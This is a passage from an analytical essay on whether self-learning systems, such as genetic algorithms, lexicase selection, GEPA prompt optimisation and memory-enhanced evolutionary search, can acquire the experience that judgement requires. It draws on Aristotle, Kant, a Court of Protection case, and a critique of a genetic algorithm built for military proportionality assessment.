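# Whether self-learning systems can acquire the experience that judgement requires

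## What judgement is, and why it is said to need experience

Judgement is the ability to decide what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it. A philosophical tradition going back to Aristotle holds that people acquire it through experience, not through instruction alone, which is why a student can master a subject and still decide badly in practice. Some computer programs learn in the limited sense that they change their behaviour in response to data or feedback without a person rewriting their rules. Whether such self-learning systems could acquire the experience that judgement requires depends partly on how they work and partly on what experience does for people.

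*Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a case in the English Court of Protection, shows the kind of decision at issue. In September 2015 Mr B was 73 and had an infection in his foot and leg that had spread to the bone. He refused the amputation his doctors wanted to perform and, according to the health-service magazine HSJ, said the voices he heard had told him to refuse. A long-standing mental illness left him without the legal capacity to decide for himself, so the hospital trust asked the court to decide, and Mr Justice Peter Jackson heard the case.

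Jackson had to apply a legal test under which surgeons could operate only if the operation was in Mr B's best interests. In a statement reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), he said that Mr B would die shortly without surgery, quite possibly within days, but might live for a few years with it. The test does not set how much weight a few more years of life should have against a man's wish to be left alone. The trust's barrister wanted more weight on the presumption in favour of life. According to Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?*, Jackson went to the hospital and spent over an hour with Mr B in his room. He then ruled against the trust. According to Stowe Family Law's *Court refuses lifesaving amputation for 73 year-old* (2015), staff would have had to sedate Mr B before the operation to overcome his resistance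 and again afterwards to help him with his outrage and distress, and Jackson was sure that the operation would take away what independence and dignity Mr B had left.

A year earlier the Court of Appeal had left standing a ruling that went the other way. *Court rules out enforced amputation despite lack of capacity*, a note by the law firm Hodge Jones & Allen, mentions an 83-year-old diabetic woman who also lacked capacity and had a severe foot infection. A court held that a below-knee amputation was in her best interests. The test was the same and the facts were similar in outline, so the two patients' cases presumably differed in details that an outline omits. *The place of wishes and feelings in best interests decisions* (Series, 2016) identifies one consideration in Mr B's case, his wishes and feelings, to which Jackson gave significant weight. A lawyer could turn that into a more specific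 rule, "give significant weight to the patient's wishes", but the next judge would still have to decide how much weight is significant for the next patient.

If the tradition is right, a machine needs experience, not just a larger rulebook, to make decisions of this sort or more modest ones with the same structure. This raises the questions of whether a self-learning system can acquire that experience and how it would choose what to keep. It will encounter far more situations than it can usefully store, and storing the wrong ones could leave it no better at deciding than before.

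### Aristotle on memory and particulars

Aristotle says in *Metaphysics* that experience comes from memory. All animals perceive, some also remember, and in human beings many memories of the same thing form a single experience. In medicine, for example, it is a matter of experience to judge that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many other individuals when they had a certain disease. Aristotle calls it art to judge that the remedy helps everyone of a certain constitution who has the disease, such as phlegmatic people with burning fevers. By art he means general knowledge of how to produce something.

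Aristotle ranked experience no lower than art for getting things done. A physician treats a particular person, such as Callias, rather than man in general, and a physician who knows the theory but not the individual will often fail to cure him. Aristotle still thought the person with art was wiser, because people with only experience know that a remedy works but not why, and only those who know why can teach.

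Although Aristotle does not spell this out, each memory in the Callias example joins a situation (this patient with this disease) to a decision (this remedy) and a verdict (it did him good). Without the verdicts, the physician would remember which remedies he gave but have no reason to prefer one to another. The example also assumes that the memories are of the same thing, and Aristotle does not explain there how the physician knows that Socrates has the disease Callias had. It is also unclear how much thinking the step from memory to experience involves. Aristotle suggests that it takes little when he allows other animals some small experience, but his comparison of experience to science and art suggests that it takes more.

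In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that practical wisdom needs experience. Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is the settled ability to deliberate and act well in particular situations, with the right ends in view. He observed that young people become good geometers, yet nobody expects to find a young person with practical wisdom. The objects of geometry exist by abstraction, so a clever student can grasp them without having lived long. Practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as universals, and people become familiar with particulars only over time. He thought something similar held for physics and philosophy, whose first principles come from experience. The young can recite these principles without being convinced of them.

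Aristotle used an example about diet to show why knowledge of particulars matters. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will not make anyone healthier, while someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome probably will. Aristotle thought people should have both kinds of knowledge, but that if they can have only one, it should be the knowledge about chicken. He also advised people to attend to the unproved opinions of the old and experienced no less than to proofs, because experience has given such people "an eye" with which they see correctly.

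Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson point out in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making* that Aristotle credited practical wisdom to teaching and experience without specifying what kind of either. Those missing details are most of what someone would need to know to build a system that learns it.

### Kant on the limits of rules

Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that teaching cannot make up for a lack of judgement. In his account, understanding supplies rules, and judgement decides whether a given thing falls under a given rule. A teacher who wanted to instruct a pupil in judgement would have to give him a further rule for telling when the original rule applies. But the pupil would need judgement to apply that rule too. Adding another rule only moves the problem, as it did with the finer rule about Mr B's wishes. At some point the pupil has to apply a rule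 with no other rule to guide him. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent people can practise but cannot be taught.

Kant gave the examples of a physician, a judge and a ruler, each of whom may know excellent rules well enough to teach them and still make mistakes in applying them. He explained that such a person may lack natural talent, or may not have had enough training through examples and actual practice. Experience could make up only for the lack of training. Kant wrote that a lack of talent has no remedy, and that people without talent always need examples, which he called the go-cart of judgement, after the wheeled frame that holds up a child learning to walk.

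Kant thought the one great benefit of examples was that they sharpen judgement. But he also thought they usually blur a person's grasp of the rule itself, because an example seldom fits its rule exactly, and people who rely on examples get used to treating rules as formulas rather than principles. A learner that works from a store of past cases might well pick up the same habit.

The argument is convincing in its claim that not every application of a rule can rest on consulting a further rule. It does not follow that experience supplies what is missing, and Kant himself traced much of it to nature, or "mother-wit". His notion of judgement is also broader than the one at issue in Mr B's hospital room, because it includes deciding whether an animal counts as a dog, which need not bear on what anyone ought to do. Finally, the regress concerns instructions that somebody has to interpret, and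 the passage leaves open whether it also applies to a mechanism that responds to its input without consulting instructions.

### Three claims that people run together

"Judgement needs experience" can mean at least three things, and none of them entails another.

One meaning, the contact claim, is that judgement needs contact with particular situations. Aristotle and Kant both make this claim, and the chicken, the young geometer and the learned physician all illustrate it. On a weak reading, a learner needs many particular situations in any form, so large files of other people's decisions would be enough. On a stronger reading, the learner must have been present in those situations. Jackson's hour at the bedside suggests that being present can matter when a decision has to be made, but it is not evidence that a judge's earlier decisions must be first-hand too.

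The verdict claim is that a learner also needs to find out whether what it did was right. The classical texts barely mention this, though it may matter a great deal. Aristotle's *Metaphysics* only implies it, in the phrase about the remedy doing Callias good, and Kant wrote about practice without explaining how the person practising discovers a mistake. A nurse at the front desk of an emergency department might sort patients all night and never hear what became of them, despite having more contact with particular situations than almost anyone. If the verdict claim is true, she will become faster and more confident without becoming more accurate, whereas if it is false, familiarity alone will improve her sorting. Only observation could settle which is right, and neither Aristotle nor Kant reports any.

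The ends claim, that good judgement requires the right ends, comes from Aristotle and does not appear in Kant's passage. Aristotle called the ability to achieve whatever goal one sets oneself cleverness. He held that practical wisdom requires cleverness but also moral virtue, which makes people aim at the right goals. A clever bad man can calculate correctly and get exactly what he set out to get, which is a great evil. He may have had decades of contact with particular situations, and his verdicts may be prompt and, judged by his own aim, reliable. Good ends without experience are not enough either. Children have naturally good dispositions, but Aristotle compared such dispositions, in someone without reason, to a strong body that moves without sight and stumbles badly.

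Philosophers still dispute the ends claim. Vaccarezza and colleagues set out a model that equates practical wisdom with ethical expertise, with intuitive, deliberative and emotional components. They list the objection that a skill, unlike practical wisdom, does not require a correct view of which ends are worthwhile. If the objection holds, a learner could become highly skilled at difficult decisions through practice and still lack practical wisdom.

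Anyone who treats these claims as one will misread the evidence about machines. If a program has processed a million situations, that is evidence only about the contact claim until we know what verdicts the program received. A program that pursues a goal nobody would endorse has a serious fault, but this does not show that it failed to learn.

### The steps of learning from experience

Debates about moral machines have often focused on whether a machine could have free will, consciousness or human-like rationality. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) objects that these debates are of little use to system designers because such capacities remain opaque from a computational point of view. He starts instead from what computers can and cannot do. Experience allows a similar approach, because learning from it breaks down into steps that can be examined separately, in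 a person or a program.

The learner first meets a situation $s$, meaning the circumstances in which it has to make a decision. It makes a decision $d$. If it has a policy $\pi$, that is, a mapping from situations to decisions, then $d = \pi(s)$. Sooner or later, or never, comes a verdict $v$, the signal that tells the learner whether the decision was right. The learner then either discards what happened or stores it as a case:

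$$c = (s, d, v)$$

A retention rule $R$ governs that choice, and also the deletion of older cases. If $M_t$ is the memory after $t$ situations and $c_t$ is the newest case, then

$$M_{t+1} = R(M_t, c_t)$$

The simplest retention rule is to keep everything. When a new situation arises, the learner retrieves the relevant stored cases and applies them, so its decision depends on both the situation and the memory: $d = \pi(s, M)$. The new decision may also receive a verdict, and the sequence starts again.

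The physician who treated Callias can fill in all three parts of the record, but Jackson could not, because nothing that happened after his ruling would serve as $v$. If Mr B had died within days, that would not have shown the ruling to be wrong, since Jackson had expected it. If Mr B had undergone the operation and lived for three more years, that would not by itself have shown that it was right to force it on him. The decision was normative, meaning that it concerned what ought to be done, and a measured outcome alone cannot establish whether such a decision was correct. The remedy for Callias looks like a plain matter of measurement only because everyone involved agrees that recovery is good, whereas Mr B and his doctors had no such agreement about survival.

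Faults at one step carry into later steps. If the learner stores a wrong verdict with a case, it retrieves that verdict when a similar case comes up and repeats the mistake, with a precedent to support it. A retention rule that discards uneventful cases skews the sample the learner can later retrieve from. Retrieval also depends on a measure of similarity between situations, which Aristotle did not address when he wrote of memories of the same thing.

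Aristotle also remarked, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, that people can forget a merely reasoned state but cannot forget practical wisdom. If he was right, a wise person's wisdom cannot consist of stored cases, since people often forget cases. It would have to consist of the changes those cases made in the person before they were forgotten. A machine can work in either way. It may hold $M$ as a list of records, so that deleting a record removes what that record contributed, or it may let each situation adjust $\pi$ and keep no record.

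The genetic algorithm, a search method that makes new candidate solutions from the better-scoring members of a population, is a good first place to look at this difference because it has few parts and one can see exactly what it carries forward from one round to the next. The report then covers the same kind of search with a memory, the rules for what such a memory keeps, and language-model agents, which are large language models that carry out tasks with tools over several steps and often store their past attempts. The source of the verdict, the recognition of likeness, and situations that are too rare for trial and error, or in which errors would do too much damage, need separate treatment because more storage does not by itself solve any of them. The claim about ends comes last, since a system could carry out every step without fault in pursuit of a bad end.

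## How a genetic algorithm learns, and what it keeps

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random, and scores each with a formula called the fitness function. It then makes the next population by mixing pairs of the better scorers and changing a few details at random, and repeats the process for perhaps hundreds of generations. The computer scientist John Holland laid out the method in a 1975 book. Because it needs only a way to score candidates, not a teacher who can explain what is wrong with them, it is a fair first test of how far trial and error can go towards judgement.

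### One generation, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a policy for the front desk of its emergency department, where a patient either sees a doctor at once (1) or waits (0). To keep the example small, only six kinds of patient ever turn up:

1. crushing chest pain
2. a sprained ankle
3. a newborn baby with a fever
4. sudden slurred speech
5. a sore throat
6. a request for a repeat prescription

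The designer first has to encode the policies, which means writing them in a form that the program can cut up and recombine. Here a policy is a string of six bits, one for each kind of patient in the order above. Under the policy 100110, the patients with chest pain, slurred speech and a sore throat go straight to a doctor, while the other three, including the baby, wait. There are only $2^6 = 64$ possible policies, so a person could check them all. With 54 kinds of situation there would be about 18 quadrillion.

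Scoring needs an answer key. Say the senior doctors agree that the right string is 101100. The fitness function gives a policy $\pi$ one point for each situation $s_i$ in which its decision matches the key's decision $k_i$:

$$f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\mathbf{1}[\pi(s_i)=k_i]$$

A random first population of four might look like this:

| Policy | Bits | Situations it gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
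| A | 100110 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 4 |
| B | 000100 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| C | 110101 | 1, 4, 5 | 3 |
| D | 011011 | 3 | 1 |

Next the program selects parents. In tournament selection, a common method, it draws two policies at random and makes the higher scorer a parent. D loses to every other policy, so it will have no offspring. Suppose A and B win.

Crossover cuts both parents at the same random point and swaps the tails. A cut after the third bit splits A into 100|110 and B into 000|100, so the children are 100100 and 000110. The first child scores 5, more than either parent, because it has A's correct decision on chest pain and B's correct decision on sore throats. The second has both parents' mistakes and scores 3.

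The better child, 100100, still has a 0 in third place, so the feverish baby is still left waiting. Further crossover among the descendants of A, B and C cannot fix this, because all three have a 0 there and crossover only rearranges bits that the population already has. D had a 1 in that place, but it is no longer in the population. Only mutation can now supply the 1. It flips each bit with a small probability, often about 0.01, so the chance that it flips the third bit of 100100 and leaves the other five alone is $0.01 \times 0.99^5$, or roughly one in 105. Mutation occurs regardless of whether the change helps, so it is just as likely to flip only the first bit, which would leave the patient with chest pain in the waiting room.

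### What passes to the next generation

When the program evaluates a policy, it briefly holds a situation, a decision and a score for that decision, which is everything a record of experience needs. It adds up the scores and discards the rest. It passes only policies to the next generation. The situations stay in the fitness function, which a person wrote and the search never alters.

The program works out which cases A and B each get wrong, but keeps only the total. Both score 4, so tournament selection treats them as equals. Both leave the baby to wait, but A's other mistake is to hurry a patient with a sore throat to a doctor, while B's is to leave someone with crushing chest pain waiting.

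Unlike the bred policy, a nurse who had learned from the same patients could say which one had taught her to worry about fevers in newborns. If new guidance changed the right decision for sprained ankles, she could work out which of her habits rested on the old guidance. To update the policy, the hospital would have to edit the answer key and run the search again. The nurse could also compare an unfamiliar seventh kind of patient with the six she knew, but the policy has only one bit for each of those six and so can't hold a decision for a seventh.

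A bred policy may still resemble experience in one respect. Aristotle's remark about forgetting suggests that practical wisdom outlasts the cases that formed it, and a bred policy likewise works without a record of the situations that shaped it. Some designers add a separate memory to an evolutionary search, but the plain algorithm has none. Whether the algorithm has learned anything like judgement therefore depends on what the policy can do in situations that did not shape it.

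### Breeding a rule for proportionality

The law of war requires a harder decision than the one at the front desk. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids commanders to attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers call this the rule of proportionality. The article gives a commander who wants to hit an ammunition store beside a block of flats no formula for weighing harm to the residents against the destruction of the shells. Lawyers usually judge the decision by what a reasonable military commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so it still depends on a person with experience, much as the best-interests test left the decision about Mr B's leg to a judge.

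Maathuis (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, used a genetic algorithm to evolve policies for this decision. The design is a larger version of the front-desk example. Four factors describe each possible attack: injury, death, damage to objects, and military advantage. Each factor has a few levels, such as low, medium and high, and their combinations make 54 states. A policy is a string of 54 bits that marks each state as proportional or disproportional. The fitness function gives one point for each bit that matches a table of expert rules, so scores run from 0 to 54.

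Maathuis started with 50 to 100 random policies and planned for 500 to 1,000 generations, or fewer if the scores stopped improving. Parents exchanged bits about 80% of the time, and each bit had about a 1% chance of mutating. In the first model, which counted only physical harm as injury, the best policy matched the table in all 54 states by generation 120. In the second, which also counted psychological harm, the best policy matched 52 of the 54 states by generation 250. The two mismatches were in states with medium psychological damage and high military advantage. Maathuis concludes that genetic algorithms are useful for automating the assessment and describes the result as responsible, transparent and adaptive.

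The finished policy is transparent, in that a military lawyer could look up any of the 54 states, see the decision and object to it. But she could have done the same with the expert table, in which somebody had decided all 54 states before the search began. The program used those decisions to score every policy, so at its best the search reproduced the table. Maathuis's stated motive was that few existing models revise their judgements in response to operational outcomes, yet the experiment includes neither operations nor outcomes. Outcomes might not have settled the matter anyway, just as they could not have for Mr B, because the test under the article is whether the harm that a commander expects beforehand is excessive.

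Maathuis also did not test the policies on situations left out of the scoring. Such a test would have been pointless, because each bit encodes the answer for only one state. If 14 of the 54 states were hidden from the fitness function, nothing would favour a 1 over a 0 in those places, and the finished policy would on average get seven of them right by chance. A policy that has learned that an attack is disproportionate at medium injury has therefore learned nothing about the same attack at high injury, although any commander would see that it must be disproportionate there too.

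Before the algorithm receives its input, a person must also place the attack among the 54 states by deciding, for example, that the expected number of injuries counts as "medium" and that destroying the store would be a "high" advantage. Kant's physician, who knew the rules but misapplied them, failed at this kind of step.

### Why the landscape cannot be rugged

Maathuis attributes the slower second run to a "more rugged fitness landscape" produced by psychological harm. In this metaphor from evolutionary biology, every possible policy is a point on a map, its height is its score, and its neighbours are the policies that differ from it by one bit. A landscape is rugged if it has many local optima, which are points higher than all their neighbours but lower than some other peak. A search can get stuck on one, and Maathuis suggests larger populations or more mutation as a remedy.

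The paper's scoring rule does not allow such peaks, though Maathuis does not discuss this. Suppose a policy differs from the expert table in $m$ places. Flipping any one of those $m$ bits raises the score by exactly one, because no bit's point depends on any other bit. Every imperfect policy therefore has $m$ better neighbours, so there is no lower peak where the search could get stuck. Researchers call this problem OneMax and use it as one of the easiest tests for an evolutionary algorithm.

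The task is easy enough to solve without a genetic algorithm. A program could start with a random policy, flip each bit in turn, and keep each change that raises the score. After trying all 54 bits, it would match the table perfectly, having done 55 scorings including the first. Maathuis's populations of 50 to 100 needed between 6,000 and 12,000 scorings to reach generation 120.

Including psychological harm changed what the states meant, and presumably some entries in the table, but the string was still 54 bits long and the scoring rule was the same. When a search starts from random strings, every target string is equally hard to find. The gap between 120 and 250 generations must therefore come from chance or from some difference in the program that Maathuis doesn't report. Maathuis gives only one result for each model, without the spread over repeated runs, so chance can't be ruled out.

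The two remaining errors are odd for the same reason. With a mutation rate of 0.01 and a population of 50 copies of a policy with two wrong bits, each child has about a 1.2% chance of having one error fixed and nothing else changed, so a better policy appears in about 45% of generations. A search that kept running should have fixed both errors fairly soon. A score of 52 on this test is therefore no evidence that psychological harm poses a subtler ethical problem than broken bones, though it may well do so.

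### Evolving networks on moral data

To handle situations outside its training data, a policy must be built so that learning about one situation affects its decisions in others. Neural networks are built this way. A network takes a description of a situation as a list of numbers, multiplies and combines them using adjustable weights, and produces a decision. A genetic algorithm can breed the weights as it would breed bits, a technique called neuroevolution. Since every weight affects many decisions, the network gives an answer for any situation that its designer can describe in the same terms. The answer may be bad, but the network can at least be tested on situations it wasn't trained on.

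Between 2014 and 2017, the philosophers Don Howard and Ioan Muntean proposed building moral agents this way. Muntean and Howard (2014), in *Artificial moral agents*, started from a version of virtue ethics, the tradition that descends from Aristotle, adapted to artificial agents. Muntean and Howard (2016), in *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, described an agent that would learn to classify actions as morally right, wrong or neutral, using data about how people typically behave and a set of dispositional traits. Howard and Muntean argued that neuroevolution was a promising tool for this.

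Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, gave the fullest account of why. They held that designers should base moral agents on patterns learned from data rather than on rule-following procedures. Others had suggested this, but in their view hardly anyone had put it into practice. They linked the idea to moral particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, because a consideration that favours an action in one situation may count against it in another. Particularism is close to Aristotle's point about particulars, and it explains the appeal of a network, which can give the same feature a different effect depending on what else is present.

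Howard and Muntean wrote a program in MATLAB that combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, and they offer the code and data on request. Their example comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's metaphor of a lifeboat that has room for only a few of the people in the water around it. Moving the model to NEAT remained closer to a proposal. NEAT, a method by Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, evolves the layout of a network as well as its weights, beginning with small networks and adding connections. Howard and Muntean describe both the lifeboat example and the NEAT extension as "briefly assessed".

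They are just as cautious about new situations, writing in 2016 that the agent is "supposedly able to predict a behavior consistent with the training set". One could test whether a network has learned to judge lifeboats or has only memorised some by holding back part of the data and measuring how often its verdicts on that part match those of human judges. Their summaries of the work don't include this figure. Their design is better suited to learning judgement than a table of bits, but there is little evidence so far that it works.

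Consistency with the training set is also an odd target for a moral agent. If the data describe typical behaviour and people typically overload the lifeboat, the best-scoring network will overload it too. In terms of the earlier distinction, the network could satisfy the contact claim and receive plenty of verdicts without anything in the process favouring good ends over common ones.

In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) used a different kind of pressure. They gave three agents in a text adventure game a drive for self-preservation to examine the ethical implications. They optimised one agent with NEAT, while another ran on GPT-4o, a large language model. A program can check whether an agent survived without relying on anyone's moral opinion, but if only survival earns points, decent conduct will spread only where it helps an agent survive.

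### How an average loses the rare situation

In the front-desk example each kind of patient counted once. A real department would more likely score a policy on a sample of past patients, and then the common complaints would dominate. Suppose feverish newborns make up one patient in 1,000 and the sample contains 200 patients. The probability that it contains no such baby is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{200}\approx 0.82$$

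So in about 82% of samples the third bit has no effect on any policy's score. The bit will still settle on some value, because crossover passes on neighbouring bits together and a wrong bit can spread by being next to useful ones. A sample needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the babies. Drawing a fresh sample every generation helps a little, since a baby then appears in about 18% of generations. In the other generations, nothing stops mutation and crossover from undoing the search's gains.

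Even when the sample includes a rare case, selection can favour a policy that gets it wrong. Suppose the sample has 200 patients, including one baby and 30 people with sore throats. A policy that is right about everyone except the baby scores 199. Another policy is right about the baby but sends all 30 patients with sore throats straight to a doctor unnecessarily, so it scores 170. The first policy wins every tournament between the two. Many people would prefer the second, since 30 unnecessary consultations are a nuisance and an untreated infection in a newborn can be fatal.

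The designer could make the baby worth 100 points. That would work here only because a person already knew which rare situation mattered and how much. The extra points would also do nothing in the 82% of samples without a baby. Adjusting the score is not enough to show that a policy is safe in rare events, but the selection step can make better use of the rare cases that a sample does contain.

### Selection by one case at a time

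Lee Spector, a computer scientist, introduced lexicase selection in 2012 and developed it with Thomas Helmuth and others. They designed it for genetic programming, a relative of the genetic algorithm in which the candidates are computer programs. *Particularity* (Spector, Ding and Boldi, 2023) explains the method and defends the idea behind it, that a system should adapt to the particular challenges it meets instead of averaging over them.

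To choose a parent, lexicase selection puts the cases in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first case, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one remains. If several survive every case, it picks one at random. It shuffles the cases again for the next parent.

In the front-desk example, one shuffle in six begins with the baby. D is the only policy that gets that decision right, so it becomes a parent even though it is wrong about everyone else. Under tournament selection, D had no chance of becoming a parent. If D then mates with B and the cut again falls after the third bit, one of the children is 011100, which scores 4 and sends the baby to a doctor. The lexicase column in the table below averages the outcomes over all possible shuffles. The last column is for GEPA, a more recent method that also uses results case by case.

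| Policy | Score | Tournament of two | Lexicase | GEPA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| B | 4 | 42% | 35% | 33% |
| C | 3 | 17% | 14% | 25% |
| D | 1 | 0% | 17% | 8% |

*Chance that each policy has of becoming the next parent. The percentages are calculated from the example and rounded.*

With 200 cases, the effect is weaker but persists. The only policy that gets the baby right will be chosen whenever the baby comes first in the shuffle, which happens on average once in 200 selections. If a generation needs 200 parents, that policy has about a 63% chance of being chosen at least once, however badly it does on the other cases.

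Spector and colleagues report that lexicase selection significantly improved genetic programming in areas from circuit design to software synthesis, and in some settings solved problems that selection on a single fitness number could not. They connect this to the survival of specialists, candidates that are excellent on a few cases and "atrociously bad on many others". They also cite evidence that the variety in a population has to match the variety of the challenges.

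The reported gains from using lexicase selection to train neural networks are small. Several copies of a network train on different subsets of the data, and lexicase selection decides which copy becomes the parent for the next round. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this method beat ordinary training in six of seven network designs, by 0.32 to 0.68 percentage points, and did slightly worse in the seventh. It beat tournament selection in all seven, by less than half a point each time. Researchers are again discussing whether lexicase selection deserves its reputation in genetic programming. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) offers what its subtitle calls a critical reflection on the method.

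One refinement, informed down-sampling, helps decide which situations are worth having, a choice that a learner with limited storage also faces. Scoring every candidate on every case takes a lot of computation, so programmers often use a small sample of cases in each generation. A random sample can leave out the only case of its kind. Informed down-sampling instead chooses cases by comparing which candidates pass them. If the same candidates pass two cases, the second adds no information and can be dropped. If different candidates pass them, the cases probably test different abilities, and both should be kept.

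Spector and colleagues compare random and informed sampling on programming exercises, counting how many of 100 runs produced a program that also worked on unseen tests. With 5% of the cases in each sample, random sampling succeeded in 25 runs on an exercise about counting odd numbers, while informed sampling succeeded in 98 to 100 under its three better settings. On a scoring exercise based on Scrabble, the figures were 8 for random sampling and 64 to 75 for informed sampling. But on an exercise called Small or Large, random sampling did better, succeeding in 93 runs against 69. Informed sampling also cannot distinguish between two cases if no candidate can yet handle either. This matters for rare situations, because the method treats a case that calls for a wholly new ability like any other failure.

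### GEPA and its per-example winners

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to large language models by improving their prompts, the written instructions for a task. Each candidate is a complete set of prompts for a system, and the underlying model's weights never change.

In each round, GEPA picks a parent from its pool and runs it on a few training examples. A language model then reads a record of the run, including the parent's reasoning, its score and any comments from the evaluator, such as an error message, and rewrites one of the parent's prompts to produce a child. This replaces blind mutation. If the child does better than the parent on the same examples, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

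GEPA protects the rare case through the way it chooses a parent. For every validation example, it finds the best score so far and the candidates that reached it. It excludes any candidate that another dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every example and better on at least one. It then draws a parent at random from the rest, and each candidate's chance is proportional to the number of examples on which it is best or joint best. In the front-desk table, D has a one-in-twelve chance because it leads only on the baby example.

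Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule by running the same process with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and changing only how it chose parents. They used four benchmarks, which covered multi-step questions, instruction following, fact-checking and protecting private information. The original prompts averaged 48.84%. Always choosing the candidate with the best average raised that by 6.05 points, and keeping the top four raised it by 5.11. Per-example selection raised it by 12.44, about twice as much as either. On instruction following, always choosing the best candidate scored 30.44%, below the starting prompts' 36.90%. Agrawal and colleagues explain that such a search finds one good strategy and uses up its budget trying to refine it.

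Crossover had mixed results in GEPA, where an optional step merges prompts from two lines of descent. The step raised the average over six benchmarks from 65.22% to 66.36% with GPT-4.1 Mini, but lowered it from 54.85% to 52.40% with Qwen3 8B. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to when and how often the step ran, and suggest that merging should wait until the two lines have learned different things.

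These measurements concern average scores, so they do not establish that GEPA handles rare situations well. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because the search ends by returning the candidate with the highest average on the validation set, as *AdaGEPA* (2026), a later study of the method, confirms. A specialist can survive the whole search as a possible parent and still not be returned. Its skill then reaches the user only if a descendant combined it with good general performance, and the final score would not show whether that had happened. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), which compares several methods for evolving agents, makes the related point that different processes can produce similar final gains.

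GEPA nonetheless keeps a fuller record of what happened than the genetic algorithm at the front desk. It stores every candidate's score on every validation example, so the difference between A and B would still be visible even though their totals are equal. Its prompts can also hold written instructions with examples, which a string of bits cannot. For a system that answers questions by running several searches, GEPA wrote an instruction to look for related information that the first search had missed. It added the example that if the first result gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the system should search for the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011.

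## Giving evolutionary search a memory

GEPA keeps its records only for the length of one search. If a hospital changes its guidance and reruns the front-desk algorithm, the algorithm starts from random policies, even if it found the policy it now needs the winter before. Researchers have tried to avoid this repeated work since at least 1987, when David Goldberg and Robert Smith gave each candidate two copies of every gene, so that one could be in use while the other held an older solution. Branke surveyed such schemes in *Memory Enhanced Evolutionary Algorithms for Changing Optimization Problems* (1999). One of them learned two solutions and switched between them almost instantly, but failed completely when it had to remember more than two. Branke therefore preferred an explicit memory, with its own rules for storing and recalling candidates.

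### A memory beside the population

Branke's memory is a list with ten places. Every ten generations, the program copies the best member of the population into it. The program also rescores the whole list every generation. If any score has changed, it takes this as a sign that the problem has changed, and forms a new population from the best scorers in the list and the current population combined. This leaves the list itself unchanged.

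Once the list is full, each new entry has to displace an old one. Branke decided against ranking entries by a mixture of age, score and variety, because it seemed very difficult to set the weights, and tested three simpler rules:

- *variance*: delete the entry whose loss leaves the most variance in the list
- *similar*: let the new candidate replace the entry most like it, provided that the new one scores better
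- *mindist*: find the two entries closest to each other and delete the one with the lower score

In the first test, each candidate was a list of five numbers, and the highest peak of the landscape alternated between two fixed places. After a few generations, the program with a memory clearly outperformed the one without. *Similar* and *mindist* did almost equally well, and both did significantly better than *variance*.

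The memory also held the search back. After a change, the population quickly returned to a peak it had visited before, often not the highest one. A new candidate on the lower slopes of a better peak scores worse than a stored candidate at the top of a mediocre one, so pooling new and stored candidates and keeping the best fills the population with old solutions. Performance improved when Branke replaced 25 candidates with random ones in every generation, or ran three populations side by side.

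Branke also proposed dividing the population in two. One part reads from the memory and returns to old peaks when they become useful again. The other restarts at random after every change and writes what it finds to the memory, but never reads from it. On another landscape, with five peaks whose heights changed every 50 generations, this divided design did best as long as the peaks stayed in place.

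When the peaks moved, the advantage of memory shrank quickly. A candidate at distance $d$ from the top of a peak of height $H$ scores $H/(1+0.1d^2)$ on this landscape, if the peak keeps its initial width. Suppose the peak moves by 0.6 at each change, on a scale of about 0 to 100. A stored solution that was once perfect then scores about 3.5% below the peak's height after one change and roughly a quarter below it after ten. Branke concluded that memory helps in a small set of problems, those in which the best solution keeps returning to places it has been before.

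### When a near-duplicate matters

*Similar* and *mindist* keep the memory varied by treating close neighbours as duplicates, sometimes wrongly. The right policy at the front desk was 101100, which lets patients with sore throats wait. During a diphtheria outbreak, the right policy is 101110, which doesn't. When the program finds the outbreak policy, the most similar entry in its memory is the ordinary policy, which now scores 5 to the new policy's 6, so *similar* overwrites it. If the memory holds both policies, *mindist* removes the one that is wrong for the current season, because they differ by only one bit, the smallest difference possible.

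These rules are defensible if the program can search before anyone uses its policy, because one mutation turns a policy into its near neighbour, which makes the neighbour easy to find again. But the number of bits that differ between two policies doesn't measure how much each bit matters to a patient.

Simões and Costa (2007), in *Improving Memory's Usage in Evolutionary Algorithms for Changing Environments*, tried to protect entries from earlier periods. Their rule overwrites the worst entry stored since the last change, and uses *similar* only if the program has stored nothing since then. They tested it on what was in effect the front-desk task, with 300 bits and an answer key that kept changing, and on packing a knapsack with the most valuable items it could carry. In their own algorithm, whose memory can grow and shrink, the new rule gave the best results except when the problem changed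 every ten generations. At that speed the program had usually stored nothing since the last change, so it was using *similar* most of the time.

They also found that algorithms with a fixed memory of ten places performed worse when changes came further apart. The program then had more chances to write to its memory between changes, and more often destroyed good entries. So a program that keeps recording while nothing changes can lose old experience.

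### Injecting old solutions into a new search

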